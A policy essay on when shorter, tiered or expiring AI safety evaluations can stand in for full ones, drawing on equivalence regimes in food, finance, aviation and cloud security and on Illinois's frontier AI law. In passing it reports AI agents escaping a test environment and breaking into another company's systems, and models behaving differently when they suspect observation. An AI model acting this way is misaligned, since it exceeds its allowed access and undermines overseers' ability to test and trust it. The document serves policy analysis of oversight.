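# When a tiered or time-limited AI safety certificate can count as a full evaluation

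## Full evaluations, tiers and expiring certificates

A safety evaluation of an AI model is an organised attempt to find out what harm the model could do or help people do, and how well its developer's protections work. Companies that build the most capable models run such evaluations themselves and let outside organisations run others. Some rules now require a complete evaluation before release. A developer may reach that point with only a shorter test, a certificate with an end date, or an approval from another country's regulator, and someone then has to decide whether that is enough.

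The rules mostly concern frontier models. A model is the trained network that takes in text or images and produces answers or actions. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a model as "frontier" if it is general-purpose and performs no more than a year behind the state of the art on a broad set of ability tests. As the state of the art advances, a model can stop being frontier even if nobody changes it. The public uses a system, which is the model plus the instructions, filters and tools that the developer has put around it. A developer can change the system, and with it the risk, without retraining the model.

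### What a full evaluation contains

A full evaluation is the complete assessment that a rule requires before a developer releases a model or keeps it in use. Its contents differ from rule to rule, and Krywko reported in September 2026, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that the field has no standard for a rigorous audit. But most descriptions include tests of what the model can do, tests of its safeguards, and a review of how the company behaves.

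The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from about the institute's first year, describes the usual tests of a model's abilities. Automated tests give the model large sets of questions and tasks, and a second model grades the answers against rubrics written by experts. Agent tests give the model tools and a job with many steps, such as finding a hidden "flag" in a target computer system. In red-teaming, specialists in a field like biology or hacking try to get dangerous help from the model. Uplift studies compare people who do a task with the model against people who have only existing tools, such as internet search. Automated tests take little enough labour to cover many subjects, but the institute warned against resting strong claims on them alone. Red-teaming and uplift studies go deeper but take far more labour, so they cover fewer subjects.

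All of these tests depend on elicitation, which means drawing out a model's full abilities. A model that fails a plain request may succeed with a better prompt, extra training on that kind of task, or software that lets it use tools and try again. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a claim about ability that leaves out how the testers elicited it is only a claim about one test set-up. It cites work by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, in which better elicitation on certain agent tasks changed the results much more than switching model versions did. If that holds generally, a hurried test that finds no dangerous ability is weak evidence that the ability is absent.

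Signatories to the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, must elicit a model's capabilities at least as well as the relevant bad actors could. They must also give their testing teams adequate access, including to the version of the model with the fewest protections. Testers who see only the finished product may conclude that a model can't do something when it is only refusing to.

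In safeguard tests, by contrast, testers try to get round the model's protections with trick prompts ("jailbreaks") or by retraining the model to drop its refusals. Under the European Commission's chapter, this testing should be deeper the more the decision to release the model relies on its safeguards. A developer relies entirely on filters if it argues that the model could help with a pathogen but that the filters will catch the request, and very little if it argues that the model cannot help at all.

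Neither sort of test covers the company itself, including who can copy the model's weights (the numbers that make it up), whether staff act on alerts, and how closely anyone watches the AI agents the company uses for its own research. Brundage and colleagues argue that risk arises from the interaction of digital systems, computing hardware and governance, and that a model can cause harm without going on sale. Outside evaluators have seldom seen this side of a company. Charnock, Williams and colleagues report in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) that most have tested versions of the model through an API, the remote interface that software developers use.

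The exceptions are recent and small. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several vulnerabilities that the company had not known about. That summer METR and Redwood Research investigated OpenAI, whose agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that three researchers spent six days on seven questions that the parties had agreed beforehand, and could not query the main model involved. So evaluators can work inside a company's offices and still have rather limited access.

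Developers do much of the evaluation work in-house. Outside evaluators include government bodies (the AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI), nonprofits and commercial firms. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names METR, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. Outside evaluators bring specialist knowledge and independence, but that independence is limited while companies choose their own reviewers. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes an uneven balance of power between evaluators and companies, with no uniform rules to correct it.

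### Tiers

A lighter assessment is one with less time, access or coverage than the full evaluation. It may be a lower tier of the same scheme. However, "tier" has no fixed meaning, so anyone who receives a "tier 2" result should ask what the tiers measure.

The AI Security Institute based its tiers on effort. The light tier consisted of automated tests that took a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. The standard tier added manual elicitation and some expert red-teaming, and took one to two weeks. The elevated tier, with full red-teaming and sometimes uplift studies, could take several weeks. Anthropic bases its tiers on what an evaluator may see and publish. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that first-tier evaluators conduct narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Second-tier evaluators get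 more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can publicly challenge. Third-tier evaluators also get access much like an employee's. Other schemes grade the assurance level, or how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves given its time, access and methods.

In the institute's design, a worrying result in the light tier triggered the standard tier, and a worrying result there triggered the elevated one. A model with unremarkable light results got no further testing, so the light tier was its whole evaluation. The institute said that how far one tier's results can substitute for a higher tier's is an "open scientific question", and named false negatives (dangerous abilities that the lighter test misses) as one way the substitution could fail.

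### Four claims that sound alike

A developer who writes "we already have an evaluation" may mean any of four things, and each calls for different evidence.

To claim that a lower tier is enough is to compare two assessments of the same model at the same time. The recognising authority, which decides whether to accept a substitute, must judge whether the lighter assessment would have caught what the full one would catch. It can do this partly by comparing the two scopes on paper and partly by checking records for the missed-failure rate, the share of models that pass the lighter assessment but would fail the full evaluation. The same question arises with an approval under another authority's rules, except that the comparison is between two sets of rules instead of two tiers. An equivalence finding is a decision that one assessment provides, for a stated purpose, what another was supposed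 to provide. A developer that relies on such a finding to satisfy one authority by satisfying another is using substitute compliance.

A time-limited certificate is a statement that a model or company met a standard, valid only until a set date or event. One can accept the original test and still doubt the certificate because of what has happened since. The AI Security Institute's list of reasons to test again includes new tools, longer inputs and letting customers fine-tune the model, as well as events the developer does not control, such as outsiders finding a new way past the safeguards. A material change is any change to a model, its safeguards or its use that is large enough to undo an earlier conclusion. Brundage and colleagues think an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and want findings to lapse automatically once their main assumptions fail, which would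 make the printed end date a backstop.

Applying an earlier result to a new model requires evidence that the two models are alike in abilities, tendencies, safeguards and likely use. Gathering that evidence takes some testing of the new model, so the earlier result can reduce the testing needed but can hardly remove the need for it. The AI Security Institute faced the same difficulty when it considered doing most of its testing on "proxy" models, which would be available before the final version. It did not yet know how to define "sufficiently similar".

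Unlike the other arguments, "Let us proceed now and finish later" involves no claim of equivalence, because a developer who seeks provisional approval (permission to proceed on condition that the full evaluation follows) concedes that the full evaluation is still due. The questions are then how much harm could happen before the results come in, whether anyone could reverse the release, and what the developer loses by never finishing. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but not weights that it has published.

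Evidence for one of these claims does not carry over to the others. A good record of light tests predicting full ones on the day of testing tells an authority nothing about month five. Nor does a six-month validity period show that the test behind it was adequate. (The period may even suggest more care than anyone took.)

### Why people want substitutes, and why others resist

Developers limit outside evaluations mostly to save time and protect secrets. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) argue for more outside access, but they accept that long evaluations tie up staff and can disrupt release schedules, and that deep access could expose trade secrets. Developers often put the release schedule first. The paper notes that Apollo Research, a London-based evaluator, and the AI Security Institute had less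 than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

An auditor with less access to a model's internals may sometimes be able to compensate with more queries and computing power. Goyal and colleagues tested this in two experiments on small classifiers they had trained themselves. Data and computing power mattered more than access for estimating whether a classifier treats two groups differently, but access was decisive for catching a developer who passes off a model's answer to one input as its answer to another. These results are weak evidence about frontier models, but they suggest that the access an auditor needs depends on what the auditor is looking for. Reducing access seems unwise when the auditor is looking for deliberate deception.

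Some auditors also want lighter options. Brundage and colleagues argue that a single level of scrutiny for every purpose would either weaken audits where they most need to be strong or burden everyone else for little gain. They think cheaper audits make sense where a wrong conclusion would do less damage.

Qualified people are also scarce. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs expertise to match every role on the development team. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the American think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) calls CAISI's $15 million budget too small for systematic assessment and asks for at least $100 million a year. Sexton supports mandatory vetting but worries that frontier models ship every few months while a government agency can take years to act.

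The remaining complaint is duplication. In their paper on embedded assessments, Charnock and colleagues point to outside evaluations in the EU's code of practice and to an Illinois law that requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. If the evaluation and the audit cover the same work, a developer subject to both could reasonably ask why two teams should do it.

Critics of substitutes mainly worry that people will read too much into a pass. Financial auditors have long called this the "expectations gap" because the public takes a clean audit as proof that there is no fraud, though auditors promise much less. Brundage and colleagues expect a related mistake with AI, an "abstraction error," in which readers take an auditor's correct finding about one part as a verdict on the whole. For example, a company's flagship product may be well controlled while a research model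 inside the same company has wider permissions and weaker monitoring.

In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR asked people not to regard it as having "audited" GPT-4 or Claude. It had worked under non-disclosure agreements, without the access a proper evaluation needed and with no formal expectation that its findings would affect release.

This worry applies to some degree even to a careful full evaluation. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR how hard it is to make results mean much outside the test settings. The nonprofit lab Transluce reported in August 2026 that models answered somewhat more cautiously when they took the user for an employee of an AI lab. The effects were small on average, but they are a reason to doubt that a model behaves quite the same under test as it will in public. The AI Security Institute thought the science too young for evaluations to serve as certification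 at all. These doubts also apply to a lighter assessment, which raises others of its own.

### The case of Model B

In this invented case, a law requires a full evaluation before any frontier model goes on sale. The developer of Model B asks the recognising authority to accept something else instead.

| | Full evaluation under the law | Audit that the developer offers |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Five months | Three weeks |
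| Access | Deep access to the model and the company | An interface like the public one |
| Cyber risk | Covered | Covered |
| Biological risk | Covered | Covered |
| Loss-of-control risk | Covered | Not covered |
| Information-security risk | Covered | Not covered |

Cyber risk here means help with attacking computer systems, and biological risk means help with making biological weapons. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down the model. Information security concerns theft of the model or tampering with it. The audit's certificate is valid for six months. The developer made Model B by further training Model A, which passed the full evaluation nine months ago.

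The offer depends on several of the claims. The three-week audit is meant to show that a lower tier is enough, at least for cyber and biological risk. Three weeks is about 15 working days, and the European Commission's chapter gives 20 as an appropriate minimum for most risks and methods. For loss of control and information security, the developer has no recent results and must rely on the evaluation of Model A. It must therefore argue that the old result still holds and that it applies to a different model. If the evaluation of Model A also took five months, its earliest tests are now about 14 months old.

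The developer has not asked for provisional approval, though it could. A full evaluation that began on the day the certificate took effect would end with about a month to spare, if a qualified evaluator was free to start.

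## How regulators in other fields judge that one safety rule can replace another

Anyone who receives Model B's three-week audit needs a standard for judging it. AI law is too new to provide much of one, though Illinois, California and New York have begun adding clauses about substitutes to their statutes. Regulators of food, finance, workplaces, aircraft and computer security have more experience. Each uses a written test, and a substitute that passes one test could easily fail another.

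The comparison with AI is imperfect because in most of these fields the substitute is a control, something that itself makes the product or workplace safer, such as a different way of keeping bacteria out of oysters. A safety evaluation is a check, which shows how large a risk is and lowers it only if someone acts on the result. Two checks are equivalent if they would catch the same problems, while two controls are equivalent if they leave people equally safe. Food and cloud-security regulators judge checks (inspection systems, sampling methods, outside assessments) as well as controls, so their practice is probably closest to what an AI authority would have to do.

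### The wording of the tests

The test for food comes from a World Trade Organization treaty, the Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures (SPS Agreement), which governs the health rules that members apply to imported food, animals and plants. Under Article 4, an importing country must accept another country's different measures as equivalent if the exporter "objectively demonstrates" that they achieve the importer's "appropriate level" of protection, meaning the amount of risk the importer has decided to tolerate. Codex Alimentarius, a food-standards body run by two United Nations agencies, explains how to apply the test in its *Guidelines on the Judgement of Equivalence of Sanitary Measures* (2003). An earlier Codex definition, from 1997, was looser, treating inspection systems as equivalent if they were capable of meeting the same objectives.

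The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 lets American employers depart from a workplace safety standard if they get a variance, which can be permanent or temporary. To get a permanent variance, an employer must show that its own method will keep workers "as safe and healthful as" they would be if it complied with the standard. OSHA, the agency that enforces the act, has for example let tunnelling contractors bring workers out of compressed air on newer decompression schedules than those in its standard. A temporary variance gives more time to an employer that can't comply by the date a standard takes effect because staff, equipment or building work won't be ready, much as the EU's temporary equivalence for UK clearing houses did after Brexit. The employer must take all available steps to protect its workers in the meantime, but it doesn't have to show that they will be as safe as they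 would be under the standard.

Federal aviation rules allow a new aircraft design to depart from a safety requirement if other factors compensate and "provide an equivalent level of safety". The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has used this provision to accept green pictograms over emergency exits where its rule requires the word "EXIT" in red.

Finance has the most developed practice of accepting another authority's rules. A swap is a contract in which two parties exchange payments that depend on something such as an interest rate or a company's debt. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates dealers in swaps based on securities, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates dealers in most others. Many dealers are foreign and already answer to a regulator at home. In its order for British firms, the SEC made it a prerequisite that UK requirements "produce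 regulatory outcomes that are comparable" to American ones. It applied the same prerequisite to Swiss firms. The CFTC's 2013 guidance called for foreign rules to be comparable and comprehensive, but not necessarily identical.

Regulators can compare two regimes rule by rule or by outcome. Suppose American rules require a dealer to record its phone calls, while a foreign regime requires both sides to sign a detailed confirmation of every trade. The foreign regime fails a rule-by-rule comparison because it doesn't require call recording, but it may pass a comparison of outcomes if a supervisor could reconstruct a disputed trade equally well from the signed confirmations. Both agencies have said that they compare outcomes, but Christopher Giancarlo, then the CFTC's chairman, complained in a 2018 white paper that his agency's comparisons were too close to rule-by-rule matching. An AI authority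 would also be tempted to match rules, because checking items off a list is easier to do and to defend.

The US Defense Department has a much stricter idea of equivalence. Its contractors may store sensitive military information with a commercial cloud provider only if the provider meets "security requirements equivalent to" the Moderate baseline of FedRAMP, the federal programme that approves cloud services. In a December 2023 memo, the department defined "equivalent" as complying with all of the baseline's more than 300 security controls, as confirmed by an assessor that FedRAMP recognises. The memo also did not allow an "equivalent" service to have open items from its assessment, which made the standard higher than that for FedRAMP approval itself, where a service may have some unresolved weaknesses on a schedule for repair.

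### Who has to prove it, and with what

In all five fields the burden of proof falls mainly on whoever wants the substitute. If the evidence is inconclusive, the original requirement stands.

The burden of proving equivalence is heaviest in food safety. Delev and Greaves Siew (2024), in *The Right to Refuse Equivalence of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures*, argue that Article 4 of the WTO's SPS Agreement in effect lets importing countries refuse recognition until the exporter has proved its case. They count only 36 recognition decisions since 1995. Part of the difficulty is that the two sides may use different metrics or disagree about how much weight to give a kind of scientific evidence, and developing countries find it hard to produce the evidence at all. They conclude that recognition depends on trust between the agencies, built through years of shared information and joint inspections.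 A recognising authority that has never worked with a particular AI auditor has little basis for such trust.

An employer seeking a permanent variance must prove its case by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that its claim is more likely true than not. It must also tell the affected workers, who can take part in a hearing. OSHA can inspect the workplace before it decides. In aviation, the manufacturer identifies the rule it does not meet, lists the design features that compensate, and explains why they are enough.

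Financial firms often have a regulator's help in showing that their home rules can replace the SEC's. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority itself applied to the SEC, and supplied both a comparison of the two sets of rules and an account of how it supervises and enforces. This arrangement would also be useful for AI, because one regulator can make the case once for everyone it supervises, and a developer writing about its own audit has less reason to mention the gaps. The SEC also needs an information-sharing agreement with the foreign regulator so that it can check later whether the rules it has accepted are being enforced.

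For cloud security, the contractor must obtain the provider's security plan, the assessor's test plan and report, and the list of weaknesses with evidence that they are closed. The contractor remains responsible if the provider falls short.

The authority also has duties, and the food texts describe them most clearly. The WTO (2021) reprints a committee decision under which an importing country should, on the exporter's request, explain the purpose of its measure, identify the risks it addresses and indicate the level of protection it is meant to achieve. It should attach its risk assessment or another technical justification. It should normally respond within six months, and should not ask again for information it already holds unless that information needs updating. Without these duties, the exporter would find it nearly impossible to meet the burden of proof, because it would have to guess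 what it was being compared with.

The Codex guidelines add an "objective basis for comparison", which the importing country should specify as precisely as it can before the exporter writes its submission. The comparison is likely to be qualitative for infrastructure, such as food law and the agencies that enforce it. It is likely to be quantitative for specific requirements, such as a laboratory test or a processing step, where it might measure how far each one controls a hazard. Monitoring and audit programmes fall in between. The same division would suit an AI evaluation. An authority can compare two sets of automated test results numerically, but it will need qualitative judgment to compare two reviews of whether a company's staff act on alerts.

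Under the guidelines, the judgment should also account for variability and other uncertainty in the data. An authority that refuses should give its reasons and, if possible, suggest how the applicant might meet its concerns.

Codex Alimentarius lists the 2003 guidelines alongside 2023 guidelines on recognising whole national food control systems. The food-law adviser Leprêtre reported that a Codex committee tried to merge its equivalence texts in September 2024 but sent the draft back for rewriting, partly because it did not faithfully preserve the compromises in the originals.

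### What happens after acceptance

Acceptance leaves the holder with continuing duties in every field, though they differ a good deal.

| Field | What the holder must keep doing | What can end or reopen the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Food | Apply the controls that the authority assessed | Audits, problems found in imports, or significant changes in the exporter's system |
| Finance | Follow the home rules and any added conditions | The SEC can amend or withdraw its order |
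| Workplaces, permanent variance | Follow the conditions in the order | After six months, the employer, its workers or OSHA can seek to change or revoke it |
| Workplaces, temporary variance | Protect workers and carry out a plan to comply | Expires within a year, with at most two renewals |
| Aviation | Build to the design that the FAA examined | A design change that affects the compensating features |
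| Cloud security | Keep monitoring, with a yearly check by the assessor | A failed check, or weaknesses that stay open |

In finance, a substitute rule takes on the legal force of the rule it replaces. SEC Sentinel's *The SEC's Security-Based Swap "Substituted Compliance" Regime* (2025) warns that one breach of a foreign rule can violate several American provisions at once, because the conditions for substitution refer to one another. Firms seem willing to accept this, since Gibson Dunn's *SEC and Security-Based Swap Substituted Compliance* (2025) reports that 39 of them have indicated they rely on substituted compliance orders. An AI authority could apply the same principle. If it accepts an audit on condition that the developer keeps certain safeguards running, switching them off should count as breaking the law that required the full evaluation.

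### Four standards and two decisions

People who call two rules "equivalent" may be applying any of four standards, and they often confuse them. The five tests use three of these standards.

*Same requirement* means that the substitute contains the same elements as the original. The Defense Department's cloud test is an example. This kind of test is easy to check and hard to abuse, but it leaves almost no room for a different method, even a better one.

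*Same purpose* means that both rules aim at the same risk. An audit can have the right purpose and still be ineffective, and a shared purpose alone is not enough under any of the five tests, though it comes close under the 1997 Codex definition. The SEC and CFTC compare rules' scope and objectives, among other things.

Financial regulators use the *same outcome* standard, which means that the substitute must produce the original rule's intended result, such as a dealer having enough cash to pay its customers.

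*Same level of risk* means that people are no more exposed to harm than they would be under the original rule. The workplace, aviation and food tests are versions of it. It demands more than the same outcome, because an intermediate result may be equal while the remaining risk is not. Two aircraft may both meet a limit on stopping distance, for example, and still differ in how often their brakes fail. (American medical-device law has a test called substantial equivalence, but it compares a new device with one already on sale.)

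The choice between these standards determined how the United States treated European oysters. American law lets the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accept foreign food controls only if they provide at least the same level of protection as the comparable American ones. To apply this test to the EU's controls on raw shellfish, FDA experts reviewed documents, consulted European officials and visited Spain and the Netherlands (Federal Register, 2020). They found that most of the European measures, though different, protected consumers at least as well as the American ones, but that some gaps in the system left consumers less protected.

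Under the standard it used, the FDA accepted the EU system after the European Commission rewrote two guides to add controls on growing areas and specific sampling methods. The FDA would have had to refuse if it had insisted on the same requirement, since the two systems regulate differently. If the same purpose had been enough, it could have accepted the EU system without fixing the gaps. The sampling methods are the part most like an AI evaluation, because they concern how well a check finds contamination.

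The FDA also narrowed what it accepted. The FDA's *Equivalence Determination Regarding the European Union Food Safety Control System* (2018) had proposed a finding about the EU's system, but the final version covered only Spain and the Netherlands. Within those countries, it covered only "Class A" waters, from which people can eat shellfish directly, where the authorities had applied and verified the extra controls. Other member states would have to show that they had done the same. Pesticide residues, additives and labelling stayed under American rules because the FDA had not assessed the European ones. The finding therefore depended on how particular authorities carried out the controls, not just on the written rules. By analogy, accepting one auditor's three-week audit would be no reason to accept another's, even if both worked from the same written plan.

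This careful review took years. Daily Intake's *FDA and the European Commission Finalize First Food Safety Equivalence Determinations* (2020) reports that the FDA had kept out live and fresh European shellfish since the 1980s, and the EU had kept out American shellfish since 2010. According to the FDA's timeline, experts on both sides had recommended a finding of equivalence by November 2015, almost five years before the final decision. No frontier model stays at the frontier that long, so an AI authority that wants to use a standard this demanding would do better to apply it to a type of audit in advance than to each model as it arrives. The WTO committee's decision allows the same choice in food safety, where a country can recognise a single measure or a whole system.

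The SEC's decision on UK dealers depended on the same choice of standard. American and British capital rules have much the same purpose, to ensure that a dealer that loses money can still pay what it owes. But the American rule requires a dealer's liquid assets, those it could sell quickly, to be worth more than its liabilities. The British rules follow the international standards for banks, which let a firm count some assets that would be hard to sell in a crisis, so a dealer could meet them and still run short of cash.

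The SEC accepted British capital rules in place of its own only with conditions about liquid assets, because it wanted comparable outcomes. FindKnowDo's *SEC Acts on Substituted Compliance for German, French, UK, and Spanish SBSDs* reports that the SEC later added another capital condition to the French and UK orders for the same reason. If the SEC had required identical rules, UK firms would have had to comply twice, and if it had required only the same purpose, the British rules would have passed without conditions. A footnote in the SEC's *Order Granting Conditional Substituted Compliance in Connection With Certain Requirements* explains that the agency allows substitution because American rules may duplicate foreign ones even where both sets "implement similar goals and lead to similar results". Duplication is wasteful when both the goals and the results are similar, but the capital rules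 shared only similar goals.

In both decisions the authority identified a specific shortfall and asked for a specific measure to fill it. Most disputes about lighter AI audits could be handled the same way. An authority that treats equivalence as a yes-or-no question will tend either to reject a useful audit or to accept one with a gap.

### Why the authority has to state its level first

Suppose a developer shows that its lighter audit misses 1 dangerous model in 50. Whether that is good enough depends on the miss rate the authority will tolerate, or at least on how many dangerous models the full evaluation misses. If nobody has stated either, the developer cannot prove equivalence however good its evidence is, because the authority can always ask for more. The WTO committee's guidelines say the same about food, that choosing the level of protection "logically precedes" choosing measures.

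Countries do not always set a level of protection. In *Australia – Salmon*, a dispute over Australia's ban on uncooked Canadian salmon, the WTO's Appellate Body found that members have an implicit duty to do so, as Delev and Greaves Siew explain. The level may be in words or numbers, but it must be reasonably clear. If a country has not set one, a tribunal may infer it from the measures the country actually applies, though panels have done this inconsistently. Few rulings have tested the equivalence article itself, and Regan (2012) regretted that the issue was not discussed in a dispute over Chinese poultry that raised it directly.

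A substitute is harder to judge when the importing country's own rule falls short of the level of protection it has announced. On one reading, the substitute must reach the announced level, so an exporting country's measure could be rejected even if it protects consumers better than the importing country's does. Delev and Greaves Siew prefer the reading on which a substitute need only do as well as the importing country's own measures do in practice. They rely on the WTO committee's view that the importing country should recognise a measure with the same effect as its own, and deal separately with any gap between its own measure and its announced level.

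The second reading seems fairer for AI, at least between developers, because it would be odd to reject a shorter audit for missing a danger that the full evaluation would also have missed. But if the full evaluation is much weaker than lawmakers supposed, accepting audits that only match it extends that weakness to more models, each with an official finding that it is as safe as the law requires. The AI Security Institute's doubts about using evaluations as certification suggest that the difference between what lawmakers supposed and what the evaluation achieves could be large. An authority can limit the damage by publishing both what it wants the evaluation to achieve and what it thinks the evaluation achieves now.

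Stating a level of safety as a number is much harder for AI than for aircraft. Under FAA guidance, catastrophic failures of an aircraft system should occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Engineers can work towards that figure because they know how often components fail and can calculate what happens when several fail together. Nobody has failure rates for the parts of a language model, and the harms that AI rules are mainly meant to prevent have rarely or never happened.

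A record without harm is weak evidence of low risk unless it covers many trials. If each of *n* independent trials has a probability *p* of causing harm, the chance of seeing no harm at all is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives *n* ≈ 3/*p*, so showing with 95% confidence that the risk per trial is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without harm. If each released model counts as one trial, 30 models without a catastrophe show, with the same confidence, only that the risk per model is below about 10%.

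Counting conversations instead of models gives far more trials but does not help much, because conversations are neither independent nor alike. The few people who want a weapon will keep trying until they find an approach that works.

So most existing levels are described in words rather than numbers. Developers' safety policies describe thresholds such as giving a novice significant help towards making a biological weapon, and signatories to the EU's code of practice write their own criteria for acceptable risk. An authority that used such criteria would be judging a developer's substitute by a level the developer had chosen.

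### A process as the level

A stated process can serve as the required level of safety, so the level need not be a number. The food rules have always allowed this in principle, since a level of protection may be qualitative. The workplace and aviation tests go further. When OSHA judges a proposed method for protecting tunnel workers from decompression sickness, it compares the method with the safety that would result from following its standard. The standard defines the level, and OSHA does not first decide how many workers may fall ill. In the same way, an AI authority could define the required level as the confidence a competent team would have after five months with deep access to the model and the company.

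The authority may then treat every step of the process as essential, which turns the same-level standard into the same-requirement standard. That happened with cloud security, where the list of controls became the definition of equivalence. A developer with a faster method could not show that it was as good, because the authority would never have said what the slower method was supposed to achieve.

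An authority can avoid this by writing down what each part of the process is for and which failures it should catch. The Codex guidelines expect roughly the same of an importing country, which should give the reason for its measure, explain how the measure achieves the country's level of protection, and where possible state how far it controls the hazard. For Model B, the entry on biological risk might read: "Testers who are at least as skilled as a capable misuser, and who have access to a version of the model that does not refuse, would find out whether the model gives a novice substantial help towards a biological weapon." This entry contains no probability, but a developer can still offer evidence that an alternative evaluation meets it.

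It also identifies the weakness in the three-week audit more usefully than the audit's length does. The auditors worked through an interface like the public one, so the model may have refused questions it could have answered. Using the aviation idea of a compensating factor, the developer could give the same auditors more computing time and a version of the model without refusals, and argue that this makes up for the shorter period. The argument might fail, but the authority would have a specific claim to judge.

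This approach would not work for some parts of a full evaluation, because nobody can yet say with much confidence what they catch. Tests for loss of control are probably the clearest example, since a capable model may behave differently when it suspects it is being tested. The current tests are only the best that anyone knows how to run. An authority that can't say what the full version would find has no basis for deciding that a shorter version would find it too, so it should require the steps as written.

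## What AI laws accept in place of their own requirements

California, New York and Illinois regulate the companies that build the largest AI models, and each state's law has an "interoperability clause" that lets a developer satisfy some of its state duties by following a federal rule. Only the Illinois clause covers audits, so it is the closest thing in American law to a test of whether one assessment of an AI developer can replace another. The EU's AI Act gives developers several ways to meet its requirements. A rival Illinois bill would have accepted much less than either the Illinois law or the AI Act.

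### What the Illinois clause would replace

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* puts its heaviest duties on "large frontier developers", companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and took in more than $500 million the year before. Each must publish and follow a framework describing how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk, which is the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The definition covers only harm that results from the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. These developers must also report serious incidents and hire an independent auditor every year.

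Governor JB Pritzker signed the Act in July 2026 (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). It takes effect on January 1, 2027, but its framework and audit duties begin a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*.

The Illinois Act requires the auditor to judge whether a company has substantially complied with its duties on frameworks and disclosure, and to assess the company's internal controls. It does not require the auditor to test a model. A company that set itself lax thresholds and kept to them could pass, so the audit is not a full evaluation of the company's models.

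Under the interoperability clause, Section 17, the state decides whether a federal law, regulation or guidance document is a good enough substitute for its own requirements, and any developer that follows an accepted one can benefit. The developer of Model B could not use its three-week audit under a clause like this unless a federal rule called for such audits and the state had already accepted that rule.

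### The four conditions

The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 0538*, as signed, leaves the decision to the state's emergency management agency, in consultation with the attorney general. The agency must list on its website one or more federal documents that meet all four conditions.

**Incident reporting.** The federal document must have reporting requirements "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" the state's. Illinois counts four things as critical safety incidents:

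- theft of a model's weights, or tampering with them, that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

A developer must report an incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that it has occurred. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

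This condition is fairly easy to apply because the agency can compare deadlines and definitions side by side, but it is harder when a federal rule is stricter in one respect and looser in another. A rule that set a 24-hour deadline for all reports but didn't require developers to report deceptive models would be stricter than Illinois's on timing and weaker on the type of incident that gives the most evidence about loss of control. The Act has no method for weighing one against the other. The agency should probably not let faster reporting make up for missing coverage, since a quick report of one kind of incident doesn't help someone who needed to hear about another.

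The federal document "does not need to require critical safety incident reporting to the State of Illinois", so the agency cannot reject a federal rule merely because incident reports go to the federal government. Without this concession the clause would rarely apply, since Congress is unlikely to make companies report to Illinois. But from 2029 the agency must publish a yearly report on the incidents it has reviewed, and it may receive no incident reports from developers that rely on a federal rule.

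To be accepted in place of Illinois's requirements, a federal document must be "intended to assess, detect, or mitigate the catastrophic risk", in ways "substantially equivalent to this Act". The condition depends on intention, so a federal rule that aimed to find dangerous abilities by methods like Illinois's would meet it even if it never found any. Of the four standards that regulators in other fields use, this is closest to *same purpose*, though the words "substantially equivalent" add a little of *same requirement*. The agency does not have to check whether federal officials enforce the rule, whereas the SEC examined supervision and enforcement before it accepted British rules for swap dealers. Because the condition reads "assess, detect, *or* mitigate", a rule that only assesses risk may be enough.

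This drafting has a reasonable defence. An emergency management agency can work out a rule's purpose by reading it, but has no obvious way to measure its results. Illinois has also never stated what results its Act should produce. Developers choose their own thresholds and mitigations, so the Act sets no level of safety for a federal rule to match.

**Audits.** The federal document must require large developers to undergo independent third-party audits, again with requirements substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter. This is the most demanding condition, because the Illinois audit rules are detailed:

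- The company must hire an auditor every year.
- The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience of employing or contracting experts in the safety of frontier models.
- Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result.
- The company must provide all the material the auditor reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what it publishes. It may insist that the auditor read this material on its premises and limit note-taking.
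- The company must publish the report, with appropriate redactions, within 30 days of receiving it.

The Act's audit condition calls for federal audits of a developer's "assessment of catastrophic risks and critical safety incident reporting". Illinois's own audit covers Section 10, on frameworks and disclosure, but the duty to report incidents is in Section 15. The audit still partly covers incidents, because the framework must describe how the company responds to them. If the agency reads the condition strictly, though, a federal audit rule copied word for word from Illinois's might fail it.

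### Guidance documents

Guidance documents can qualify as well as statutes. Agencies issue guidance to explain what they expect, and it is usually not binding. The law firm Thompson Coburn describes federal AI policy as favouring voluntary, industry-led measures, with the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as a standards body rather than an enforcer. If a clause accepted only binding federal law, there might have been no law that qualified.

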